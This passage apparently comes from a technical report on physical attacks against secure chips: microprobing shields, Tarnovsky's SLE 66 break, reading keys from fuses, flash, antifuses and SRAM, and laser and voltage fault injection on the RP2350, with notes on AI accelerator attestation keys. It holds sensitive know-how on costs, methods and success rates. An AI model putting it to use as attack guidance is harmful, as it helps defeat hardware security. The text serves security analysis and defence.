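These figures are for a target in the lowest layer. A wire directly under the shield is much more exposed, because the hole is shallow and can be narrow even with a poor instrument. When the target is one layer down, the layer-6 shield in the 32-nanometre library stops only instruments limited to ratios of 1.8 or less. The calculations slightly understate the protection shields give, because filling a hole with metal requires a wider hole than milling alone, so that the gas can reach the bottom.

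In *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks*, Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues tested a top-layer shield on the layout of an open-source processor core. The shield's wires were 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres apart. The team took 128 long wires as targets and calculated what share of the pieces of those wires got no benefit from the shield. The share was 1.5% at an aspect ratio of 5, 19.5% at 7, 45.9% at 8 and 100% at 9. Even at 5, the shield only reduced the share of the wires' area that an attacker could reach from 89% to 79%.

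Rerouting works even if the gaps are too narrow for any beam, but it takes more effort, and each new connection could ruin the chip. Wang and colleagues counted the connections needed to open a square window three wire spacings on each side. A single wire that snakes back and forth needs two new traces. A layer of separate parallel wires needs three traces, with six vertical connections down to the shield. Two layers of shield need nine traces and 18 vertical connections, and the traces are about five times as long in total. The team concluded that the best of the shields they compared has two layers with wires at right angles to each other, placed in the middle of the stack instead of at the top, but it still left a considerable area exposed.

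Shi and colleagues also scored four kinds of published defence. A "yes" means that the defence stops the attack.

| Defence | Bypass | Reroute | Disabling the shield, or a back-side attack | Predicting the test pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analog shield | Weakly | No | No | Not applicable |
| Shield with a randomised layout | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shield with encrypted test patterns | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
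| Detector for probes on selected wires | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | Not applicable |

The "yes" entries under bypass need some caution, because the same team's own top-layer shield did badly against good instruments. The fourth column is more worrying. However fine the mesh is, it depends on a comparison circuit and an alarm signal somewhere on the die, and an attacker with the netlist can look for these and disable them. An attacker can also come in from the back side, where there is no mesh. *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017) rates the probe detector more favorably. It says the detector works against needles from the back side, but that an attacker could work out the protected signal from other wires that the detector doesn't monitor.

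All of these results come from calculations on chip layouts. Nobody in these studies milled a chip, so the results show which attacks the geometry allows but not how often an operator would succeed.

### Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon SLE 66

Tarnovsky's attack is one of the best-documented cases of an outsider doing this work on a commercial product. He was a former US Army computer-security specialist who ran a small California consultancy called Flylogic. In February 2010 he told the Black Hat security conference how he had broken Infineon's SLE 66PE, a family of chips used in computers, satellite TV equipment and the Xbox 360.

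After stripping and imaging spare chips, he stacked the pictures in Adobe Photoshop to plan a route through an intact one. He aimed for the processor core because instructions there had to be unencrypted, while the chip encrypted information everywhere else, according to Redmondmag's *Black Hat*. The mesh would disable the chip if he broke its circuits, so he mapped them and bridged them with new connections, which makes this a reroute attack in the terms used above. He could then open holes 3 micrometres across and place a needle on the bus to read its signals. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software, which he called a "huge problem", according to Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*.

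Redmondmag and Robertson both report that this took six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports about nine. IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), a post from Tarnovsky's side, gives the most detailed account and supports the shorter figure, with four months spent on obstacles common to all chips with features under 200 nanometres and about two months on the analysis itself. The obstacles were the electrical load of the needles, powering the chip inside the FIB, handling its low internal voltage, cutting metal without causing shorts, and the small size of the die.

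So about two-thirds of Tarnovsky's effort went into skills he could reuse. He also told Wilson that the delay was due less to the vendors' defences than to "me learning how to do it". His next target of the same generation might then have taken closer to two months than six. The 2011 post lists several competing chip families to which the techniques apply, although at the time of the talk he hadn't yet tried them on another maker's chips.

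The reports give his $200,000 estimate of the commercial price of the first success, but not what he actually spent. He paid $350 an hour for microscope time and went through many chips and needles. If a later chip took seven hours, all on the microscope, the machine time would cost $2,450, a little over 1% of that estimate.

Several features of the chip helped him, according to the 2011 post:

- Opening the shield carried no penalty, so a failed repair cost him time but not the chip.
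- At power-on the chip always started from an external clock, which let the attacker control the timing.
- It began by running unencrypted code from a hidden ROM.
- The layout was very modular, which presumably made it easier to find the right block.
- The design was based on a 600-nanometre version from about 1998, and only three metal layers lay beneath the shield in the areas of interest.

The post also praises the chip for its consistent mesh, which was divided into sections, and for its memory encryption, which was powerful if the customer used it properly. People remembered Tarnovsky calling the chip the best device on the market. The post is much harsher about a rival ST chip, whose shield had gaps of 1 to 2 micrometres even though the chip had recently been certified at a high level.

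Tarnovsky said Infineon first told him that what he had done was impossible, then stopped responding after he sent a video and some code. In its public reply, the company told Robertson that it had known this type of attack was possible when it tested the chips, but that independent tests had found the attack too hard to threaten most customers. Joerg Borchert, a vice president at Infineon, called the risk manageable because each attack breaks into only one computer. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standards for Trusted Platform Modules, said it had never claimed that a physical attack was impossible.

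Borchert's argument holds only if each chip has its own secret. Many pay-TV cards shared secrets, and a line of AI accelerators that all shared one key would have the same weakness. In June 2010 Infineon (2010) announced that Germany's information security office had certified the SLE 78, a new chip family with a technology called Integrity Guard. Chip designs take years, so the SLE 78 was almost certainly not a response to a talk four months earlier.

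### What better protection would add, and what it costs

A conventional shield takes up at least one whole wiring layer, and each additional layer makes the chip more expensive to manufacture. Gao, Wang and colleagues tried a cheaper method in *iPROBE V2*. They gathered the sensitive wires of an encryption circuit into one compact block and routed some of the circuit's own signal wires above and below it as shields. They also placed the comparison circuits that raise the alarm inside the protected zone, where they are harder to disable.

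| Protection | Added delay | Added area | Added power | Added wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front side only | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Front and back sides | 0.6% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 23.7% |

The area open to electrical probing fell by nearly 80% from both sides, and it fell to zero from the front for FIBs with low aspect ratios. However, the wiring in the two-sided version was so crowded that the team had to move the upper shield to a higher layer, which left the front less well protected than in the one-sided version.

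These overheads are for the encryption circuit alone. If the security circuits used 1% of an accelerator's power, a 7% increase in their power use would raise the chip's total by 0.07%. Overhead is therefore a weak reason to leave the security block of a large chip unshielded, though the designers would still need to find room for the wiring and test the result.

Protection on the back side is less complete. Gao and colleagues calculated that no FIB could get between shield wires in the second metal layer, because wires that close to the transistors are so fine and closely spaced. But their method only addresses attacks that make electrical contact. Switching transistors give off faint infrared light, which an attacker can record through the silicon without touching a wire, and a mesh can't detect this. Bonding two dies back to back would hide both back sides, but it sounds expensive and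 might make a hot chip harder to cool.

Another approach splits each sensitive bit into several random-looking parts, so that any single wire is useless to the attacker, who has to probe all the parts in the same clock cycle. The simplest version replaces one logic gate with eight, and the area grows roughly with the square of the number of probes the circuit must withstand. Wang and colleagues point out that a FIB can create as many contacts as the attacker has equipment to record, and can also tamper with the source of the random bits.

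Erasing the keys when an alarm is triggered needs very little circuitry and may do the most to raise the cost of repeating an attack. Suppose an experienced operator succeeds on 80% of attempts, and an accelerator costs $30,000. Erasure means that every failure loses the key, including failures the operator could otherwise have recovered from. If the accelerator is useless without that key, the operator loses one chip for every four successes. That adds $7,500 to the cost of each success, compared with about $3,200 for seven hours of FIB time and staff at the University of Washington's rates. The success rate and chip price are assumptions, but erasure would probably cost this attacker more than the FIB time and staff. An attacker who needs the key from one particular chip gets only one attempt.

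False alarms would cost the owner money. If one accelerator in a thousand erased itself by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 of them would lose 100 a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Manufacturers could limit the loss by offering to inspect returned chips and load new keys into them. How a chip can destroy its key also depends on where the key is stored. Flash and static RAM can be erased, but a blown fuse can't be restored. A chip could scramble a key stored in fuses by blowing the remaining ones, but only if the attacker leaves it enough power and time.

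A battery denies the attacker a chance to work on the chip while it is switched off. IBM's 4758, a security module for banks, kept its circuits inside a membrane with four overlapping zigzag conductors, potted in a material so similar to them that an attacker would struggle to find them. Anderson and his students tried hard to attack it between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way through the hardware. Anderson and a colleague did find flaws in the commands that its banking software accepted, and could use them to extract keys without opening the box. A battery isn't enough without a good barrier. In 2018 Skorobogatov exposed the battery-powered chip of an authentication token while it was still running.

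## Reading keys and code directly from memory

Microprobing needs a working chip, but an attacker who can see the state of the memory cells can usually leave the chip switched off, so its shields and sensors can't respond. The attacker can also destroy the chip while copying the key.

The right instrument depends on what makes a bit a 0 or a 1.

| Memory | What the attacker looks for | Instrument | Power during reading | Published example |
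| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask ROM | The pattern of a layer | Optical or electron microscope | Off | Program memories of old video games |
| Fuse | A cut, melted or thinned link | Optical or electron microscope | Off | Fuses from the 1970s onwards |
| Flash and EEPROM | Trapped charge | Electron microscope | Off | 16 kilobytes at 130 nm |
| Antifuse | A path that lets charge drain away | Focused ion beam (FIB) | Off | 4,096 bits, read in pairs, at 40 nm |
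| SRAM | A change in current when a laser warms the cell | Laser microscope | On | A 256-bit key at 20 nm |

### Mask ROM and fuses

Mask ROM is the easiest type of memory to read. Zonenberg and colleagues note that video-game enthusiasts and archivists extract old mask ROMs on a large scale, using free software to turn photographs into data. Chips made from the same masks have identical mask ROM contents, so they all share any secret stored there.

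Fuses come in several kinds. In the oldest, a factory laser cuts metal strips on the top layer, and an optical microscope shows the cuts as soon as the package is open. In a metal fuse, a strong current melts a short wire. The gap in one example from the 1970s is about 700 nanometres wide, large enough to see through an optical microscope. Many later fuses are strips of silicon with a metal-rich coating. A current pushes the coating towards one end, which raises the resistance from about 150 ohms to over 3,000. The silicon strip stays whole, but an electron microscope shows where the coating is missing.

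An attacker who can expose the right layer of a chip and get time on an electron microscope can read a key stored in ordinary fuses. Zonenberg and colleagues report that at least one well-known security testing firm already assumed attackers could read flash, ROM and fuses, but considered antifuses safe.

### Flash and EEPROM

Flash memory and the closely related EEPROM store each bit as electric charge. An electron microscope can detect that charge as a slight difference in brightness if the operator can expose the cells without disturbing it.

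In *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump*, Skorobogatov (2017) describes reading 48 kilobytes of program code from the controller of a disposable insulin pump. Diabetes patients wanted to understand the pump so they could build automatic dosing systems around it. The controller was a 250-nanometre chip with five metal layers, and he knew of no cheaper attack that could defeat its read protection. He took 96 images of the memory and got the error rate below 0.005%, or about 20 wrong bits in 393,000. He imaged several chips to produce an error-free file, and a used pump loaded with it behaved like a new one.

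Skorobogatov could use several chips because they all held the same program. An attacker who wants a key that exists in only one chip has no second copy to compare. But at Skorobogatov's error rate, a 256-bit key would be read without error about 99 times in 100, so the bigger risk is ruining the chip during preparation.

Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) had only one chip to work with in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*. It was a 16-kilobyte EEPROM, made on a 130-nanometre process, from the airbag control module of a Mercedes van. An electrical surge had made holes in the packages of both the processor and the memory chip and vaporised some of the wiring and silicon.

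They practised on blank chips of the same type. They needed to fill only two of these with known data to work out where each bit was and how the chip calculated its error-correction bits. The real chip stored six error-correction bits for every 32 bits of data, and the pair found no mismatch anywhere in the memory. They then loaded the crash data into a donor module, which produced a normal accident report showing that the van had braked from 54 to 19 kilometres per hour before the impact.

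This is good evidence that a skilled team can read a unique sample on the first attempt, though it is a single case and the preparation method is proprietary. Skorobogatov and Vertal estimate that the laboratory costs more than several hundred thousand euros. They expect smaller process nodes to need better preparation and imaging, and larger memories to need automation. But a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so a large memory offers little protection once the attacker knows where the key is.

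The data in the airbag module was not encrypted. Skorobogatov and Vertal say encryption would not have stopped them, because an attacker can bypass it by exploiting flaws in memory controllers or by microprobing. But both methods need a working chip, and theirs was burnt out. A second, working chip could have supplied the key only if both chips used the same one.

### The IOActive antifuse attack

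An antifuse in a modern chip is a modified transistor. Writing a 1 breaks through an insulating film that can be as thin as one nanometre. An ordinary electron microscope can't show a hole in such a thin film. A transmission electron microscope can, but the laboratory must first cut a very thin slice from the chip, and each slice contains only one bit or a few neighbouring ones.

A commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly over $3,000 per slice. At one bit per slice, a 256-bit key would cost about $770,000 and take 256 days of laboratory time, though they put the cost more cautiously at over half a million dollars. An article in an engineering magazine in 2000 was even more pessimistic about the attacker's prospects, and assumed that each bit would use up a whole die. Estimates like these had supported the vendors' claims that antifuses were secure.

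The team instead used passive voltage contrast, which detects the hole's electrical effect rather than the hole itself. They removed the wiring above the memory and scanned the exposed contacts with a FIB at low power. The beam adds positive charge wherever it lands. If the antifuse is programmed, the charge drains away through the broken film and the contact looks bright. If it isn't, the charge builds up and pulls back electrons that would otherwise reach the detector, so the contact looks dark. The team had predicted the opposite pattern and had to revise their explanation of how the cell behaved under the beam. An electron beam can't read this memory the same way because its negative charge keeps the transistors in the cells switched off.

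The target was the RP2350, a 40-nanometre microcontroller that costs about a dollar and has an antifuse memory designed by Synopsys. Raspberry Pi, which makes the chip, was offering $20,000 to anyone who could extract a 128-bit secret from it. The antifuse memory takes up about 1.4% of the die, and the attacker can damage the rest without losing the secret.

Before reading a key, the team needed an address map showing which cell holds which bit. To make it, they wrote known patterns into test chips and looked for them in the images. This took two test chips and about three days. In their white paper on the hacking challenge, Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks for all of the first-time work. After that, each target chip takes a day of preparation and a few hours of FIB time.

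The memory consists of 24 blocks of 4,096 bits, and the team read one whole block in about an hour, not counting the day of preparation. Reading all 24 would take about a day. According to the white paper, the University of Washington charged $200 an hour for a FIB and $165 an hour for an operator in early 2025. Five hours of both would have cost about $1,800, less than 1/400 of the cost of cutting a slice for every bit.

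An active shield hardly hinders this attack, because the chip is powered off and the shield's wires have been removed. Preparing the chip can still destroy the data. One common method of removing layers set every antifuse in a test chip to 1, so the team avoided it afterwards. The team describes the risk of damaging a chip as small but gives no failure rate.

### What the attack can't yet read

The main limit is that two antifuses share each contact. A bright contact means at least one of the two holds a 1, so the image gives the logical OR of the pair. If the second antifuse of every pair is blank, the attacker gets the whole key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be common, because the RP2350 sets access permissions by memory page, and a page may well hold only one key.

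Their white paper also suggests that an attacker could find the key by trial and error if both halves hold data. That looks too optimistic if the data are random. If a 128-bit key is paired with 128 unrelated random bits, about 32 contacts will be dark, and the key bits there must be 0. At each of the other 96 contacts, the key bit is 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The total uncertainty is about 88 bits, equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁶ possible keys. A computer testing a trillion keys per second would need about ten million years to try them all.

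Using the FIB to ground one row of cells at a time may allow the two halves to be read separately. In August 2025, Zonenberg and colleagues reported that their first attempt at this had failed and that they had not had time to repeat it. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* therefore says that IOActive "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction, though Raspberry Pi paid the full prize.

The team also proposed a partial defence that needs no new hardware. The designer stores each bit of the key in one half of a pair and the opposite bit in the other half. Every pair then contains a single 1, so the basic attack shows only bright contacts. Raspberry Pi recommends storing a much larger block of data in this form and calculating the key from it with a hash function, which mixes all the input bits. Spreading the block over many rows would force an attacker to make a separate edit for each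 row. If 99% of edits succeeded, an attacker who needed 100 would have a 37% chance of completing them all. The 99% figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a successful edit of this kind.

In mid-2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip that fixed most of the other flaws found in the challenge, but not this one. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes the attack as painstaking and expensive. A few thousand dollars is a lot to spend on one hobby device, but very little to spend on extracting a key that protects a whole product line.

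It is less certain how far the result extends to other chips. In *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025), IOActive considers it highly likely that every product that uses the same family of Synopsys memory on the same 40-nanometre process is vulnerable. It expected the technique to work widely but hadn't tested it on other makers' antifuses or on other process nodes. The physical principle is general enough that designers should take the warning seriously. In June 2026, though, Hepp and colleagues still listed antifuses as a remedy against attackers who read keys out of memory.

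### Reading SRAM with a laser

The attacker has to read SRAM while the memory is powered, though the rest of the chip can be off. In thermal laser stimulation, an infrared laser warms one transistor at a time through the back side of the die. The heat slightly changes the current that the memory draws, and the spots in a cell that produce this change depend on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. The laser's wavelength is too long to flip the bit.

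The microscopes normally used to read keys from memory with a laser cost $500,000 to $1 million. In *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*, Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues (2020) did the same for under $110,000 by adapting a laser station sold for fault-injection tests. Their main target was a 20-nanometre FPGA, a chip whose circuit the customer can configure, which kept a 256-bit key in battery-backed SRAM. The silicon was already exposed on the back, so the chip needed no preparation. Finding the memory took about five minutes. Scanning the key took seven minutes, compared with the 1.2 minutes a professional microscope would have needed.

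The team already had the address map from an earlier study, so these times cover only the exploitation phase. They also scanned the 1-kilobyte SRAM of a 180-nanometre microcontroller, which took 43 minutes, compared with 4.8 minutes on professional equipment. The sample drifted during the long scan, which blurred part of the image. They showed that they could read individual bits but didn't extract the whole memory.

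The laser spot is about one micrometre wide, so Krachenfels and colleagues expect the method to work on cells down to about 2 micrometres across, or roughly half a micrometre with a special lens. The key cells in the 20-nanometre chip measured about 3 micrometres, some ten times the minimum size for that process. Large cells are more reliable and drain the battery more slowly, but they also made the key much easier to read than one would expect from a 20-nanometre chip. The team had not tested the method on the finned transistors used in leading-edge chips.

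Battery-backed SRAM is considered secure because tamper sensors can trigger an erasure. But the battery on this FPGA powered only the key memory, and most sensors would drain it too fast. The battery supply also had little electrical noise to hide the signal, which helped the attackers. Adding noise to the battery line is a promising defence that hardly shortens the battery's life. A barrier around the whole module, like the one on IBM's 4758, would keep the laser away from the chip.

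A newer attack targets chips that are running with their tamper alarms on. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) lowered the supply voltage of 28-nanometre FPGAs so quickly that the logic stopped before it could respond, while the registers and SRAM kept their contents. They then read secret bits with a laser microscope. They also read them without opening the package, by measuring how high-frequency signals reflected from the chip's power supply. Each method could recover the bits from a single measurement.

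The alarms in these tests were published designs that researchers had built on FPGAs, so a commercial security chip might do better. The attacker also needs direct access to the core power supply and a similar device to practise on. Still, a circuit that has stopped switching can't erase anything, so the result weakens the case for relying on erasure.

### Shared, unique and public keys

Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers not to assume that any memory on a chip is unreadable. Designers can encrypt the stored key, so that the attacker also has to find the decryption circuit among millions of gates, which is far harder than recognising the regular pattern of a memory. But if that circuit has a fixed key built into it, the fixed key is the same on every chip, so finding it adds a lot of work to the identification phase and little to the attack on each later chip.

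Synopsys now sells a one-time-programmable memory combined with an encryption engine and a physically unclonable function, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. A physically unclonable function derives a number from tiny manufacturing differences, so each chip gets its own value without storing it permanently. This removes the fixed key but doesn't rule out laser attacks. Krachenfels and colleagues cite earlier work that used thermal laser stimulation to read an SRAM-based version on a 180-nanometre chip.

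The choice of keys probably matters more than the choice of memory.

| Keys in the chips | What one extraction gives the attacker | What the next chip costs | How the manufacturer can respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same secret key in all | The secret of every chip | Nothing | Replace the key everywhere, which may be impossible if it is in fuses |
| A different secret key in each | The secret of one chip | Another extraction | Revoke one key |
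| Only a public key | Nothing secret | A separate change to each chip | No need to replace the key |

IOActive likewise saw no significant additional risk from its own attack for products with a different secret in each device, but a substantial risk for products that share a secret. It also expects a real attacker to buy several samples in case one is damaged, but spares help only if the chips share a key.

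Suppose an attacker wants the attestation keys of 1,000 accelerators and each extraction takes one and a half days, the middle of the white paper's range for the RP2350. If the chips share a key, the attacker needs only one successful extraction after the first-time work. If every key is different, the job takes 1,500 working days, or about six years for one team, and destroys 1,000 accelerators, which would cost $30 million at $30,000 each. An accelerator would almost certainly take longer to attack than a small microcontroller, so the real difference between the two cases would be larger.

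Giving each chip a unique key doesn't protect information that all the chips share. If every chip uses its own key to decrypt the same firmware, an attacker who extracts one key can read the firmware for all of them. Unique keys also don't help if someone steals the manufacturer's signing key, because the thief could then certify any number of false identities without opening a chip.

Licence checks and secure boot need only a public key, and reading a public key doesn't help an attacker. Hepp and colleagues scored a case in which reading the memory gives the attacker total control of a device, including its secure boot. That can happen only if the boot check depends on a secret key. Zonenberg and colleagues note that their extraction doesn't bypass the RP2350's secure boot, which uses fuses that hold only the hash of a public key.

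An attacker would have to replace that hash, and antifuses make this difficult because a 1 can never go back to 0. About half the bits of a 256-bit hash are 1. Even someone who could write to the locked fuses would need a replacement key whose hash had a 1 in all of those roughly 128 places, and each key tried has about a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of that. Making the running chip skip the check is much easier, as other entrants in the RP2350 challenge did.

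## Making a chip skip its own checks with lasers and electromagnetic pulses

To get past a licence check or secure boot, an attacker has to make the chip accept a licence or program it should reject. Fault injection can do this by disturbing the chip very briefly at the moment it runs the check. The chip has to be running, but the attacker doesn't have to touch or rewire anything on the die.

### Why a brief disturbance changes the result

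A digital chip works in steps timed by a clock. At each tick, small storage cells called flip-flops record the results of the logic that feeds them, which must arrive before the tick. If the supply voltage dips, the transistors switch more slowly, the result arrives late and the flip-flop records the wrong value. A badly timed clock tick has the same effect. *SoK: A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the two methods produced identical faults. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces voltages in the part of the chip beneath it. These voltages can delay signals or disturb a flip-flop just as it records, and both effects may occur in the same attack.

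A laser changes bits more directly. Light of a suitable wavelength frees electrons in the silicon, and the electric field inside a transistor turns them into a short burst of current. *Pew Pew, Precisely*, by NetSPI, a security company that builds such equipment, describes transistors as extremely inefficient light detectors. Attackers usually aim infrared lasers at the transistors through the back of the die.

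A wrong bit may make the processor carry out a different instruction, use the wrong data, or in effect skip an instruction. Most faults crash the chip or do nothing useful. A signature check is an attractive target because its result is a single yes or no. An attacker without the private key couldn't forge a modern signature with any known computer, but may be able to start unsigned software just by making the chip skip the one instruction that acts on a "no".

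Debug locks are attractive targets for a similar reason. Engineers use a chip's debug port to stop the processor and read its memory, and manufacturers usually disable the port before sale. The lock depends on a few bits, and an attacker who changes them may be able to read everything the processor can. Attackers can also sometimes work out a key by causing a fault in a cipher and comparing the faulty output with the correct one.

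### Comparing the three methods

| | Voltage | Electromagnetic | Laser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it disturbs | Everything on the same power supply | The area near the coil | As little as one bit |
| Preparation | Access to the supply, often with changes to the circuit board | Usually none | Opening the package and exposing the silicon |
| Equipment price | $50 to $600 | Under $50 to over $10,000 | About $500 to $250,000 |
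| Main risk to the chip | Usually just a crash | Damage from too strong a pulse | Damage during preparation, or a lock-up from too strong a pulse |

Most of the prices for voltage and electromagnetic tools come from Liu and colleagues. The under-$50 electromagnetic tool is an open-source design that its makers described in an announcement from IACR (2023), the association of cryptology researchers. *Keyless Entry* (2025), a forensic paper on defeating the write protection of common storage chips, chose electromagnetic pulses because they are localised and need no changes to the hardware. It ruled out lasers because using them would have required thinning the package.

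Liu and colleagues also collected success rates from published attacks: 1.4% for voltage or clock faults, about 2% for electromagnetic faults and close to 100% for lasers. These rates are only a rough guide because they come from different experiments on different chips, but the much higher rate for lasers may explain why laboratories pay for them.

Fast, complex chips are harder targets. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021), a review of more than 50 papers, found that high clock speeds, several cores and many simultaneous processes make it difficult to place a fault precisely. Liu and colleagues point out that these features don't prevent faults, and that a higher clock speed can raise the success rate. An accelerator may run its security checks on a small separate processor, where the complexity of the rest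 of the chip would protect them much less.

### Searching for position, timing and strength

An attacker has to find the right position, moment and pulse strength at once. For example, a laser search covering 10,000 positions, 1,000 moments and 10 strengths would have 100 million combinations and take 116 days at ten attempts per second. If the attacker could rule out 99% of the die beforehand, the search would take 28 hours.

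In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) narrowed the search for places to aim a laser on the RP2350, the microcontroller from the antifuse attack. He ran a program that repeatedly switched the bits controlling debug access and photographed the transistors' faint infrared glow through the back of the die. Subtracting images of the chip switching different bits removed most of the light from other circuits. Each comparison took about 11 hours, and he made five. He then scanned only 0.006% of the chip's logic area and found two places where a laser could restore debug access.

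Plin had full control of the chip during this search and locked it only afterwards. An attacker would have to calibrate on one chip and attack another. This should work because the chips have the same layout, but Plin reports results for only one sample. An accelerator's owner might not be able to get an unlocked sample.

Once the attacker has good settings, the time an attack takes depends on the probability p that each attempt succeeds and the number of attempts per second, r. On average, the attack takes 1/p attempts, or 1/(p r) seconds. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time at ten attempts per minute takes ten minutes on average, while one that succeeds 0.1% of the time at 1,000 attempts per minute takes one minute.

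IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) reports measured success rates for voltage faults on the RP2350. With the chip's defences at their strongest, about one attempt in 625,000 succeeded. At 30 attempts per second, a success takes about 5.8 hours on average. The chance of success within that time is 63%, and reaching 95% takes three times as long.

Restart time matters just as much. If a large accelerator took 30 seconds to restart after each attempt, a successful attack would take 217 days on average at the same success rate. IOActive's test was also easier than a real attack, because the test program gave a clean timing signal and ran the vulnerable instruction repeatedly. The company thinks a real attack by this method alone might take several months. Zhang and Lu (2026) likewise list unclear timing, low success rates and damage to hardware among the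 main obstacles to attacking secure boot.

### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 is one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against faults, according to *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a talk by stacksmashing and nsr, two of the people who broke it. Four glitch detectors sit at different places on the die. Each compares two storage cells that should always agree, and resets the chip if they don't. A redundancy coprocessor, a small unit attached to the main processor, checks that the startup code runs in the right order without missing a step, and stops the chip if it finds an invalid state. IOActive reports that two security firms tested the secure boot and the detectors for months before the chip's release.

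In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid submissions and paid all four in full. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency: Tales from the RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five. Four used fault injection, and the other, by IOActive, read the antifuses.

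| Attack | Method | What the fault achieved | Fixed in the 2025 revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cullen | Voltage | The chip misread its security settings and allowed debugging | Yes |
| Muench | Voltage | The chip ran unsigned code after a restart | Yes |
| Courdesses | Laser | The signature check examined the wrong data | Yes |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic, two faults | The chip failed to lock its protected memory | Yes |
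| IOActive | Focused ion beam (FIB) | No fault needed | No |

The attackers got past the detectors in different ways. Cullen disturbed a power supply that the detectors didn't monitor. Muench attacked while the chip was running on a slower clock, for which the detectors were not calibrated. The laser and electromagnetic pulses were too localised to trigger detectors elsewhere on the die. Muench's attack also exploited the handover from code that was well protected against faults to code that treated whatever it received as having already passed the checks.

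Muench called the work "a multi-month project" with many dead ends. Keysight's *Security Highlight* estimates that the equipment needed to repeat Cullen's attack costs well under $1,000. Muench and colleagues' *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* notes that Cullen's attack and the laser attack both require irreversible changes to the chip, which may destroy it.

The contestants had advantages that attackers of an AI accelerator would probably lack. Raspberry Pi had published the startup code, the chips were cheap, and Hextree had designed a test board that made the power supply and clock easier to reach. But the $20,000 reward is small compared with the value of many unlocked accelerators.

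Raspberry Pi made the fixes by changing the chip's metal wiring, including the wiring that encodes the startup code, so it couldn't apply them to chips it had already sold. By then it had sold over half a million boards with the chip. For two of the four fault attacks, owners of older chips could permanently switch off the vulnerable feature, though in one case this meant losing firmware updates over USB. They could do nothing about the other two attacks.

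The revised chip had been public for a little over a year when Plin reported a successful attack to Raspberry Pi in July 2026. After calibration, the attack restored debug access in as little as five seconds, with the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. Plin then recovered a 128-bit test secret. The chip holds eight copies of the permanent setting that disables debugging, but a single register (a small store in the running chip) can override it, and he attacked that register. He concludes that new firmware can't fully prevent the attack, because an attacker can stop the processor or start it in a recovery mode in which the firmware doesn't run.

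### The price of a laser

Commercial laser stations cost up to $150,000 and simpler ones about $10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*. The security laboratory at Ledger, a cryptocurrency-wallet maker, says the high price is largely due to microscope lenses and precise positioning. The laboratory designed a simpler second bench because not all of its work needed the same accuracy, according to its *Mounting a low-cost laser bench* (2022).

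Research from Royal Holloway, a British university, had suggested that much of that precision was unnecessary. *High precision laser fault injection using low-cost components* reports that low power and imprecise focus work equally well on microcontrollers. The researchers built a cheap workstation that could aim separate faults at consecutive instructions, which they say the usual laboratory equipment cannot do.

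Keysight reports that Courdesses built the system for his RP2350 attack for under €1,000. NetSPI's RayV Lite, an open-source design from 2024, costs under $500 and uses a 3D-printed microscope frame. A rig from the security company Fraktal costs under €500, according to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection Rig*.

NetSPI tested the RayV Lite on 180-nanometre microcontrollers and controlled the target's clock to give a weak laser more time to act. NetSPI expects denser chips to need more power or better optics. Courdesses's system worked on a 40-nanometre chip running its normal startup code, which is much stronger evidence of what a hobbyist can do than the RayV Lite tests.

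Plin's 2026 set-up cost about $250,000, more than Courdesses's. Some of the difference may be because Plin's attack set chosen bits in a register, while Courdesses needed only to corrupt one instruction, but nobody has shown how much of Plin's equipment the attack needs. Raspberry Pi said after the challenge that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of laser attacks.

Chips designed specifically to protect secrets have also failed against lasers. Hériveaux (2021), in *Defeating A Secure Element With Multiple Laser Fault Injections*, attacked a secure memory chip from a Bitcoin wallet without inside knowledge of its design. He tried attacks with one, two and four faults before finding a two-fault attack that worked. Abdellatif and Hériveaux, in *DeepCover DS28C36*, used a double laser fault against a chip from another manufacturer.

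### Detectors, repeated checks and random delays

In IOActive's tests, up to 14% of voltage faults succeeded with the RP2350's detectors at their lowest setting, and nearly 7% at the second highest. At the highest setting, the rate was almost 90,000 times lower than at the lowest. But the detectors are off by default, according to Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350’s security features* (2025), so a customer has to know to turn them on.

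Repeating a check forces the attacker to cause several faults in the same run. If each fault succeeds independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. The table assumes ten attempts per second.

| Faults needed | Average time if p = 1% | Average time if p = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
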